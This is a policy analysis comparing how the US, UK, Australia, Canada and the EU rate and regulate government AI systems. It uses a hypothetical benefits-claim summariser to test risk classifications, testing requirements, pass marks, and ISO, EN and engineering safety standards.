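None of those duties applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date they take effect for systems on the Annex III list. The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026 and are not binding.

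### If the model only summarises

Suppose the office removes the recommendation. The model still summarises each file, but the caseworker sees no "pay" or "refuse" and has to reach a view alone. Everything else stays the same, including the four minutes.

| Rules | Summary and recommendation | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High-impact | Depends on whether caseworkers rely on the summary or open the file |
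| Australia | High | High |
| Canada (invented score of 95) | Level III | Probably still Level III |
| EU | High-risk | Possibly exempt, unless the summary profiles the claimant |

In the United States, the office could now argue that the decision is based on the file and the caseworker's own judgement. Whether that is true depends on how often caseworkers open the original documents, which can be checked in the computer logs. If they open them in nine claims out of ten, the argument is sound, but if they do so in only one out of ten, the summary is still a principal basis for the decision, regardless of what the procedure manual requires.

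Under the EU rules, the office could claim that summarising falls under the exception for preparatory tasks. It would have a good case if the model listed the documents and their dates. A summary that called the claimant "moderately disabled and able to do desk work" would be an evaluation of her health, and the exception would not apply. The draft guidelines treat the exceptions as narrow and require the office to document its reasoning.

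The Australian rating stays high because the omissions remain, and a single high risk is enough to make the overall rating high. In Canada, the one question about the type of decision is worth at most eight points. If the office lost all eight, it would still score 87, or 51.5 per cent. Other answers might change too, but not those about personal data or the effect of a mistake on a claimant, and those areas account for most of the points.

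Australia and Canada have the better answer. Removing the recommendation has some value because a caseworker who sees "refuse" on the screen may simply agree with it. But the summariser still omits as much as before, and a hurried caseworker is no more likely to find the missing letter, so an agency that makes this change to avoid a high-impact rating has addressed only one of the two risks.

### What happened at the American deadline

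US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Environmental Protection Agency changed its rating of an AI records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, so the requirements for high-impact AI no longer applied to them. The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

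The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, some of which help review breast exams and colonoscopies. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, although agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

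FedScoop found very few waivers. The Energy Department had one waiving independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that draws lessons from past documents. The department had also labelled the tool not high-impact, and such tools need no waiver, so either the label was wrong or the waiver was unnecessary.

The new ratings may be correct, although their timing looks suspicious because they spared the agencies work just as it fell due. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and most of what it produces, such as meeting notes and draft emails, is not a principal basis for any decision about a person's rights or safety. Oak Ridge may have labelled it high-impact out of caution and then read the definition more carefully. The records system is harder to judge without knowing whether officials use it to make decisions. The memorandum requires agencies to take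 non-compliant uses out of service, so the change at Veterans Affairs would be avoidance only if staff kept using the tools under the new label.

FedScoop's findings therefore show that agencies can lower their own ratings at the last minute, but not that any did so to avoid the rules. Someone with access to the systems could find out by asking who uses each one, for which decisions, and what else those people consult. OMB can demand the written determination for any use on the presumed list, but a general office assistant is not on that list and may not have one.

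The inquiry could not detect uses that agencies had rated too low from the start, because their labels never changed. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. That may be right, but only an outsider who examined their inventories could confirm it. The General Services Administration's inventory did not give risk levels, so readers could not tell which uses to question.

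### Whether agencies should rate themselves

In all four systems, the organisation that makes the first rating has an interest in a low one, because a high rating requires more time and money. American and Australian agencies rate their own uses, Canadian departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and EU providers classify their own products. The officials whose Robodebt proposal misinformed Cabinet, for example, would probably not have given the scheme a high rating.

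Even so, sorting by self-assessment is much better than no sorting. Suppose a government has 300 AI uses, of which 30 are dangerous, and enough reviewers for 40 full reviews a year. If the reviewers chose at random, they would find four of the dangerous uses on average. If they instead reviewed 40 uses that agencies had rated high, and these included only half of the dangerous ones, they would find 15, almost four times as many.

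The 15 dangerous uses it misses are likely to be those whose owners most wanted a low rating or least understood the law. Checking low-rated uses at random would find few of them, because they are scattered among 260. But if 12 of the 15 are among 50 low-rated uses in areas such as benefits, policing and immigration, an outside official could concentrate on those 50. Checking a rating takes far less time than a full review, perhaps a tenth. By giving up two full reviews, the government could check 20 of the 50 ratings and expect to find about five dangerous uses, which it would then review first.

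Such checks work best when the rating rests on facts that an outsider can establish. An outsider can easily verify whether a system handles benefit claims, but needs logs, interviews and some argument to establish whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The American definition more accurately describes what makes a use dangerous, because it is based on what the AI contributes to the decision. But a plain list of sensitive areas is more reliable for deciding which uses get a second look, because an agency can't easily argue that the list doesn't cover its system.

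## What governments require of their own AI systems

An agency that rates a use of AI as high-impact or high-risk must produce evidence before it can rely on the system. Governments are fairly specific about the kinds of evidence they want, such as a test, a written assessment, a named official and a way to appeal, but they seldom specify how good the results must be.

### Seven American practices

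Vought's memorandum sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The benefits office would have to do the following:

1. Test before deployment. The tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, and the office must plan how to reduce the risks it finds. If the supplier won't reveal its code or model, the office can send the system queries and study the answers, or hand over test data and get the results back.
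2. Write an impact assessment. This covers the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the data, the costs, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. It also covers the effects of not using the AI. An independent reviewer adds comments, and an official then signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the running system. Staff look for harm, for changes to the system, and for changes in the claims it handles.
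4. Train the operators. The training must be specific to this system, so a general course on AI would not be enough.
5. Provide human oversight, with a fail-safe "when practicable". The caseworker's screen might refuse to accept a "refuse" decision until she has opened the medical letters.
6. Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The office can extend its existing appeals process to cover this.
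7. Let caseworkers and the public give feedback, and use it.

The independent reviewer looks for concerns and gaps in the written impact assessment, but does not have to rerun the tests or open any claim files.

An agency must stop any high-impact use that lacks these practices or whose risks it can't properly reduce. It must also have a plan to suspend a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level". The memorandum doesn't define that level or specify when a risk has been properly reduced. An office that skipped its impact assessment would clearly be in breach, but one that completed every document and recorded 5,000 faulty summaries a year could argue that it complied.

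Not all agencies stopped using AI systems that plainly fell short of the requirements. The Department of Labor told FedScoop after the April 2026 deadline that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either, and two of the State Department's high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The memorandum required these agencies to switch the systems off unless they held waivers or were running certified pilots.

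### American contracts

An American agency often depends on its supplier for the evidence, so OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets rules for contracts. It applies to contracts put out to bid since the end of September 2025, and to older ones on renewal. It does not cover common commercial software that includes some AI, such as a word processor that suggests spellings.

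The strictest terms concern testing. An agency that evaluates a system independently must define its own test data, which must closely resemble the data the live system will handle. The supplier should have no access to this data, because it could tune its system to do well on files it has already seen. The benefits office would need perhaps 1,000 closed claims that it had never shared with the supplier. The supplier must allow enough access and time for the test. If the supplier runs the tests, its results must be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable".

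Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without its explicit consent.

The rules on updates are weaker. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. It also asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. If the benefits office left these terms out, the supplier could replace the model in June, and the office's April test results would be for a model it no longer used. Vought's memorandum calls for reassessment after a significant modification, but the office would have to know about the change to reassess it.

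Contracts for language models must also reflect the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" principles, which call for factual accuracy, acknowledgement of uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the Pentagon's version, which gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles. OMB's 2025 memorandum sets no such deadline for a supplier whose summariser leaves out medical letters, but the benefits office could write one into its contract.

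### British guidance, and some numbers

British departments have more documents to follow but fewer firm duties. The clearest duty is that central departments, and the arm's-length bodies in scope, must use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) to tell the public about the algorithmic tools they use in making decisions. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK government, 2025), a set of ten principles, includes this requirement. Other public bodies are only encouraged to publish, so a local council could use the same benefits summariser without publishing a record.

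Under the Playbook, people should also validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and organisations should have an AI review board or a programme-level board. The Playbook remains in use, and the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, refers teams to the Playbook's principles.

The toolkit describes itself as "a starting point" and lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept. Teams score the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is easy to do but can put risks in the wrong order. At the benefits office, missing documents are almost certain (5) to do somebody moderate harm (3), which gives a score of 15. A misread benefit rule is unlikely (2) but catastrophic (5), which gives only 10.

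In the earlier comparison of a veto with a delay, the losses were 10,400 weeks of benefit from missing documents and 260,000 from a misread rule. If the chance of a misread rule is one in ten, which is "unlikely" on the toolkit's scale, the expected loss is 26,000 weeks. That is two and a half times the loss from missing documents, yet the misread rule gets the lower score because an impact of 5 counts for less than twice as much as an impact of 3, although the harm is 25 times as great.

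*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a testing framework that departments can use, written for the cross-government testing community. Its nine modules run from checking the data to monitoring the live system. Teams write down their performance targets during planning, and the testing ends with a report that recommends deployment, deployment with conditions, or more work. Departments can adapt the framework, which is "not a checklist or a rigid standard".

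One measure it suggests is the override rate, the share of AI decisions that people reverse. Boban warns that a high rate may indicate a poor model or a lack of trust. A low rate is ambiguous too. If caseworkers at the benefits office overrule the model in one claim out of 200, its recommendations may be excellent, or the caseworkers may lack the time to challenge them.

The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has gone further and proposed pass marks. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sorts services into four tiers and places "benefits triage" in the second highest. A service in that tier must meet four floors:

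- It gives the correct output for at least 92 per cent of a test set.
- Its accuracy differs by no more than 5 percentage points between protected groups.
- It makes unsupported claims in no more than 2 per cent of cases.
- It correctly refuses at least 95 per cent of unsafe or out-of-scope requests.

A service that falls below a minimum value must pause. Departments may set stricter values but need a governance board's approval to relax them. The document's legal weight is less clear, because it describes seven commitments as mandatory, including a named owner and a monitoring plan, but also calls itself a reference model and its numbers "reference defaults". A reviewer should ask whether the department has formally adopted them.

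These floors would not protect the benefits office's claimants very well. If a summary counts as correct when it mentions every relevant document, the 92 per cent floor permits 8,000 faulty summaries a year, ten times as many as the office now produces. The limit on unsupported claims wouldn't catch these, because a summary that leaves out a medical letter may contain nothing false.

The fairness floor has a similar weakness. Suppose 10,000 of the claimants are disabled, and the model's summaries omit something from 500 of their files (5 per cent) and 300 of the other 90,000 (0.33 per cent). The gap is 4.7 percentage points, so the system passes, although disabled claimants are 15 times as likely to get a faulty summary. A limit on the ratio between the two rates would have caught this.

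CDDO is stricter than OMB about model changes. If the supplier of a service in this tier changes the model it runs on, the department must pause the service, retest it and update the public record.

The same document draws on an AI assurance questionnaire and includes a four-point scale for judging the answers. A bare assertion such as "We have tested this" scores 1. To score 4, a team needs evidence, a control for each risk, an owner for each control, and a way of learning from problems. The scale would help a board notice an unsupported answer, but it grades only how well the team supports its answer, so a team could score 4 for a thorough account of a system that works badly.

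### Australia and Canada

Australian agencies are phasing in an AI impact assessment until April 2027. The full version covers fairness, reliability and safety, privacy, transparency, accountability, and how people can contest a decision. The federal policy on AI also requires agencies to name an owner for each use in scope, keep an internal register of uses, and publish a statement about how they use AI.

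The Digital Transformation Agency's AI technical standard covers the engineering of a system through design, data, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and retirement. It separates required steps from recommended ones. Agencies set their own criteria for success, so the benefits office would have to show that it had chosen a target for the share of summaries that are complete and tested against it, but it could set that target at 99 per cent or 95.

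Canada ties its duties to the impact level from its questionnaire. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, every department must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results, and tell people how to challenge a decision. Further duties begin at higher levels:

- At Levels II and III, the department must obtain a peer review from at least one qualified expert, who may come from government, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist firm. At Level IV, it needs at least two. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.
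- At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.
- The department's deputy head must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

A single point on the questionnaire can change which of these duties apply. The benefits summariser was at Level III with 61 mitigation points. One more point would put it at Level II, where the office would no longer need its deputy head's approval and the directive would no longer require a caseworker to make the final decision.

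Canada's peer review is more independent than the American review because the expert can come from outside government. It also happens before launch, and the public can read the expert's findings. However, the department chooses the expert, and it can still launch the system after a critical review if its deputy head accepts the risk.

### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act puts most of the technical work on the provider. For a high-risk system, Articles 9 to 15 require the provider to:

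- manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9)
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias (Article 10)
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs (Articles 11 and 12)
- give the deployer instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits (Article 13)
- design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it (Article 14)
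- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions (Article 15).

Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. Article 43 lets the provider do this check itself for a system that evaluates benefit claims, but an outside body must check some biometric systems.

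As the deployer, the benefits office has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time per case, but a court or regulator could reasonably conclude that four minutes is not adequate support.

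Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The benefits office would describe who is affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what the office will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under Article 49, the provider registers the system in an EU database and the office registers its use. The office may not use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered.

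These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed them to December 2027. If a system for public authorities was on the market before the duties began, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave it until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. On that timetable, the benefits office could launch its summariser in mid-2027 and run it for about three years before the high-risk requirements applied.

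### The requirements compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Canada | EU, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment, reflecting real outcomes | Before launch; teams adapt a shared framework | Technical standard covers each stage | Before launch, including for bias | Provider tests against thresholds it chose in advance |
| Numerical thresholds | Agency decides | Reference floors, such as 92% accuracy | Agency decides | Department decides | Provider decides and declares its accuracy |
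| Independent check | Colleague outside the project | Reference model requires external audit in the top tier | Federal committee advises on some uses | Peer review from Level II | Provider checks itself, except for some biometric systems |
| Human oversight | Must suit a high-impact use | People validate high-risk decisions | Agency explains its approach | Person decides at Levels III and IV | Competent staff who can override the system |
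| Appeal | Human review and appeal when appropriate | Reference model expects a defined route | Agency explains how people can contest decisions | Department tells people how to challenge a decision | Right to an explanation; national law governs appeals |
| Publication | Inventory of uses; summaries of waivers | ATRS record for central bodies in scope | Agency-wide statement | Questionnaire results and peer review | Public database, with exceptions such as policing |
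| Consequence of breach | Agency must stop the use | Reference model tells the service to pause | Internal accountability | Treasury Board compliance measures | Regulators can order correction or withdrawal; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |

Most of these consequences depend on the government correcting itself. The EU is the main exception, because a regulator outside the deploying agency can order that agency to act.

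### What a reviewer would receive

If the benefits office were an American agency, a reviewer could expect to receive:

- the impact assessment, including the comparison with the old process
- the test results and the plan for reducing risks
- the supplier's documentation, and the contract terms on testing and updates
- the monitoring plan and the caseworkers' training records
- a description of the appeals process
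- any waiver or pilot certificate

If it were a British department that had adopted CDDO's model, the reviewer would receive:

- a one-page account of the service, with its risk tier
- a comparison of the AI with a manual or rules-based alternative, made during the pilot
- the data protection and equality impact assessments
- a model card, which is a short description of the model and its limits
- an evidence tracker, which lists each claim about the service, where the evidence is, and who is responsible for it
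- the test report and its recommendation
- the scored list of risks
- the log of decisions made at each phase, and reports of any incidents
- the ATRS record

The British file is better organised for an outsider, because the tracker shows where to check each claim. Both files compare the AI with another way of doing the work. Without that comparison, a reviewer can't tell whether 800 faulty summaries a year is worse than how caseworkers did when they read the case files themselves.

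Either file could be complete and still omit the two facts that matter most at the benefits office, which are how long caseworkers have for each claim (four minutes) and whether the model's written instructions match the benefit rules. The UK government's toolkit asks teams which laws are relevant, but its minimum list covers human rights, equality, data protection, intellectual property, social value and AI. It omits the law that governs the service itself, which is the kind of law that Robodebt broke. A reviewer should ask for a lawyer's signed comparison of the instructions with the benefit rules, and for a week of records showing how long caseworkers spend on each claim.

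### Who should choose the pass mark

Governments leave the pass mark to agencies mainly because AI uses differ so much. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, American agencies reported about 3,600 uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. No single accuracy threshold would suit all of them. A benefits summariser that was wrong six times out of ten would be useless, but a tool that searches old records for people with unclaimed pensions could be wrong that often and still be valuable if staff checked every match before writing to anyone.

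A fixed national minimum can also prevent an improvement, because OMB, unlike the office using the system, does not know the office's old error rate. Suppose caseworkers who read the whole file overlooked a relevant document in 2 per cent of claims, and the rate is 0.8 per cent for caseworkers with the summariser. A minimum of 99.5 per cent accuracy would require the office to shut the system down and return to the higher error rate.

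Another argument for letting each agency set its own minimum score is that the agency is then responsible for defending it. If a central office set the minimum at 95 per cent and a system that scored 96 harmed people, the agency could say that it had met the standard.

The first argument against this discretion is that it gives agencies an incentive to set targets after seeing their results. Suppose the benefits office hopes for 99.5 per cent, gets 99.2, and then writes 99 into its report as the target. The report would give the correct result but wrongly imply that the office had set that target before the test. A reviewer could not tell without access to the earlier drafts.

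Agencies have also used their discretion to loosen other requirements. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, said that using AI to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. OPM may be right about tools that only help a human evaluator, but agencies that follow its reading would not have to apply any of the seven practices to these uses.

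The Department of Homeland Security went further by prohibiting officials from denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's Chief AI Officer can now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including its prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and governmentwide policy and the officer documents the reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, he pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. OMB's minimum practices still apply because they are governmentwide policy, but they do not ban denials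 based solely on AI.

Some agencies might welcome more direction, since an agency with no accepted way to measure a risk will struggle to choose a sensible limit for it. GAO found in March 2026 that OMB's guidance did not fully address the privacy risks of AI. It recommended that OMB give agencies performance metrics for the effects on privacy and guidance on auditing models that contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*.

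It is better to let the agency choose its pass mark but control when and how it does so. The agency should record the mark before seeing any results, explain the choice, and publish both the mark and the explanation. The EU's Article 9 already requires thresholds to be set in advance, though it leaves the choice to the provider. A central office could add default floors for common uses such as benefits and require written reasons for any lower figure, much as CDDO proposes. It would have to choose the measure carefully, because a system can meet a precise floor and still do a great deal of harm, as the 92 per cent example shows.

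A useful pass mark for the benefits office would be based on the number of claimants affected rather than the number of faulty summaries. For example, the office might require that no more than 200 people a year lose a payment because of a missing document, and that all of them get it back within four weeks. With 800 faulty summaries a year, and assuming that each uncaught fault leads to a lost payment, caseworkers would have to catch at least three out of four. Testing the model alone would not show whether they do, so the office would have to give caseworkers summaries with known omissions, allow them the usual four minutes, and count how many omissions they notice.

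## International quality and safety standards

Standards bodies publish dozens of documents on AI and safety, and a certificate can cover anything from a company's paperwork to the reliability of a valve. A benefits office that has to choose its own pass mark may want to rely on its supplier's certificates, but it first needs to know whether a certified supplier could still sell it a summariser that omits decisive medical letters, and which standard, if any, would reveal the fault.

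### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must assess its AI's risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as validating a system before release, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

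ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates. A supplier hires a certification body, which usually proceeds as follows:

1. Auditors read the supplier's policies and risk assessments to decide whether it is ready for a full audit.
2. They interview staff and sample records to see whether the supplier meets the standard and follows its own procedures.
3. If they find a serious failure to meet a requirement, the supplier must correct it before it gets a certificate.
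4. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year and carry out a fuller audit before renewing it.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), covers how much certifiers' auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. A national accreditation body can check a certifier against this standard, but some certifiers operate without accreditation, so the office should ask whether its supplier's certifier is accredited.

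A certified supplier could still sell the faulty summariser. Its engineers might know that the model leaves something out of 0.8 per cent of files. They could record omission as a risk, set a target of 99 per cent complete summaries, measure 99.2 per cent, and have the product director accept the remaining omissions. An auditor who samples those records would find a risk assessment, a target, a test and the director's approval. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no accuracy threshold, and the auditor does not run claim files through the model. The rules for certifiers reflect this limit by barring a certified company from using the certification mark in a way that suggests its product conforms.

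The certificate has some value, because an auditor might well notice if the supplier's procedures called for tests on handwritten letters and nobody ran them. The office should read the scope printed on the certificate, because a supplier may have certified its chatbot team but not the team that built the summariser.

### Guidance on impact, life cycle and risk

Three other documents come closer to the fault, but they are guidance or voluntary frameworks, and suppliers do not normally hold certificates for them.

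ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to carry out an impact assessment, including how to identify the people a system affects and the ways users might foreseeably misuse it. A supplier that followed it carefully would ask what happens to a sick claimant when a letter goes missing.

ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the stages of an AI system's life cycle. It adapts older standards for software and systems engineering and adds processes specific to AI, such as preparing data and continuing to validate a model after launch. Continued validation would help if claimants began sending photographs of letters and the supplier had never tested the system on such images.

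The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, has four functions: govern (assigning responsibility), map (establishing the context and who could be harmed), measure (testing for the risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them). NIST recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, which for the benefits office means real files and caseworkers who have four minutes for each one. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content. Confabulation does not cover omissions, which are the office's main problem, so a team that worked only from that list could miss them.

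### Product quality

ISO/IEC 25059 extends a general model of software quality to AI products, with characteristics such as functional correctness, robustness, transparency and the user's ability to control the system. It gives buyers and suppliers shared terms but does not set pass marks. The benefits office could define functional correctness in its contract as mentioning every document that bears on the claim, and require the system to do this in 99.5 per cent of 1,000 closed claims. The present summariser would probably fail that test. If the contract only requires the supplier to "follow ISO/IEC 25059", the supplier could choose an easier measure.

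Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed several AI standards as under development in July: ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of systems that process language; a revision of ISO/IEC 25059; and a series on testing AI.

### The first European standard

Under the EU AI Act, a harmonised standard has legal force that an ordinary ISO standard lacks. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the standard, and has told the EU's Ombudsman that it reviews the result before citing it in the Official Journal. A provider who follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

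CEN and CENELEC, two of those organisations, were supposed to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The other standards, including drafts on risk management, human oversight, bias and data quality, were still in development that month.

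EN 18286 has a much narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC suggested when it wrote that the standard "changes everything". The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who apply the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. That article requires a quality management system, which according to BSI, the British standards body, covers activities such as design, testing, documentation and monitoring. Accuracy is a separate duty under Article 15, and applying the standard does not create a presumption that the product meets it.

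CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* (2025) defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes meeting customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, meeting the benefits office's contract target would therefore count as quality only if the law also required it.

The draft's definition of validation is more useful, because it requires checking that the specified requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. Suppose the provider limits every summary to 300 words. The model always stays within the limit, so it passes verification, but it does so by omitting letters when it summarizes long files. Proper validation would show that the limit makes the summaries unfit for deciding claims. The draft mentions real-world testing and independent expert review only as things that verification can include. Since the provider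 can assess its own conformity, outsiders might not notice if it skipped them.

CEN and CENELEC have also given up a safeguard to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members and others comment. The committee then deals with those comments in the next version. If a disability group pointed out a gap during the enquiry, providers could follow the flawed text, with a legal presumption in their favour, until the revision appeared. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

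By October, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the one a supplier might build the summariser on. It directs their developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

### Engineering safety standards

Engineers who build weapons, chemical plants and railways start from the harm. MIL-STD-882, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, has them identify each hazard and rate how severe its worst credible result would be and how likely that is. This is the matrix in the 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E:

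| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" includes death and losses of at least US$10 million, while a loss below US$100,000 is "negligible". One claimant's lost benefit would be negligible on that scale, so the office would have to write its own definitions. Suppose it rates a lost payment as marginal and a misread benefit rule as catastrophic. Missing documents are frequent and their severity is marginal, so they are a serious risk. The misread rule has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, which also counts as frequent under the standard's numerical guide, so it is a high risk. The standard therefore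 correctly ranks the misread rule above the missing documents, whereas the British toolkit's multiplication put the missing documents first.

MIL-STD-882E warns against assessing software risk by severity and probability alone, because the probability that a software function will fail is hard to determine. It replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. It classifies software as autonomous if it can cause harm before anyone can intervene, and as influential if it only informs an operator's decision. Two categories fall between these, and a fifth covers software with no effect on safety. The standard requires more work from software developers as the software's control and the severity of the possible harm increase.

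The benefits summariser is nominally "influential" because a caseworker makes the decision. For a catastrophic hazard, that category requires analysis of the requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing. But if hurried caseworkers sign whatever the system produces, a strict reviewer could treat it as "autonomous", and the developers would then also have to analyse the detailed design and the code.

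IEC 61508 comes from industrial control. It covers safety functions, such as a sensor and valve that shut off the fuel when pressure in a boiler gets too high. Engineers work out how much each function must reduce the risk and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level has a numerical target:

| Level | Chance of failure each time, if needed no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
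|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The nearest equivalent at the benefits office would be a simple program that compares each summary with a list of the scanned documents and blocks any summary that misses one. Suppose this checker fails to catch one omission in 200, because two letters sometimes have the same date. If the office needed the checker only once a year, that failure rate would fall within the SIL 2 range. But the summariser leaves something out of 800 files a year, so the checker fails four times a year, or about 0.00046 times an hour, which is about 46 times the worst rate allowed for SIL 1. A supplier that advertised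 the checker as "SIL 2" would have wrongly used the column for safeguards that are rarely needed.

### Why failure rates don't suit language models

Even that calculation goes beyond the usual use of IEC 61508, which applies failure rates mainly to hardware. Valves of the same type wear out in similar ways, so records of old valves help predict how often new ones will fail. Conventional software fails whenever it receives an input that its developers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. The standard therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Those methods assume that someone can write down what the software should do and compare the code with that description.

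Reviewers cannot make that comparison for a language model, because nobody can write a complete rule for which sentence in a medical letter is decisive, and the model's code does not contain a readable rule for choosing what to mention. They have to rely on a measured error rate, which depends on the files as much as on the model. Suppose the summariser omits something from 3.5 per cent of files with handwritten letters and 0.5 per cent of the rest. If a tenth of files contain handwriting, the overall rate is 0.8 per cent. If the office takes over a district where people still write by hand, and the share rises to three in ten, the same model's error rate becomes 1.4 per cent.

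Adding a second model helps less than adding a second valve, because models trained on similar text tend to make errors on the same letters. If two valves each fail independently one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a second language model had the same 0.8 per cent error rate as the first and failed independently, both would miss something in only six or seven files out of 100,000. If the second model instead missed half of what the first missed, 400 of the 100,000 summaries would still be faulty.

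ISO and IEC's first answer was ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 that contains guidance but no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards.
- Class II is AI that does not fully fit those standards, but for which engineers can identify further methods that would make it acceptable.
- Class III is AI for which they cannot identify such methods.

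The report also considers how a system uses AI. A model that makes the safety decision itself needs much stronger evidence than one kept separate from the safety function. A language model that decided on its own whether to refuse sick claimants would very likely fall into Class III.

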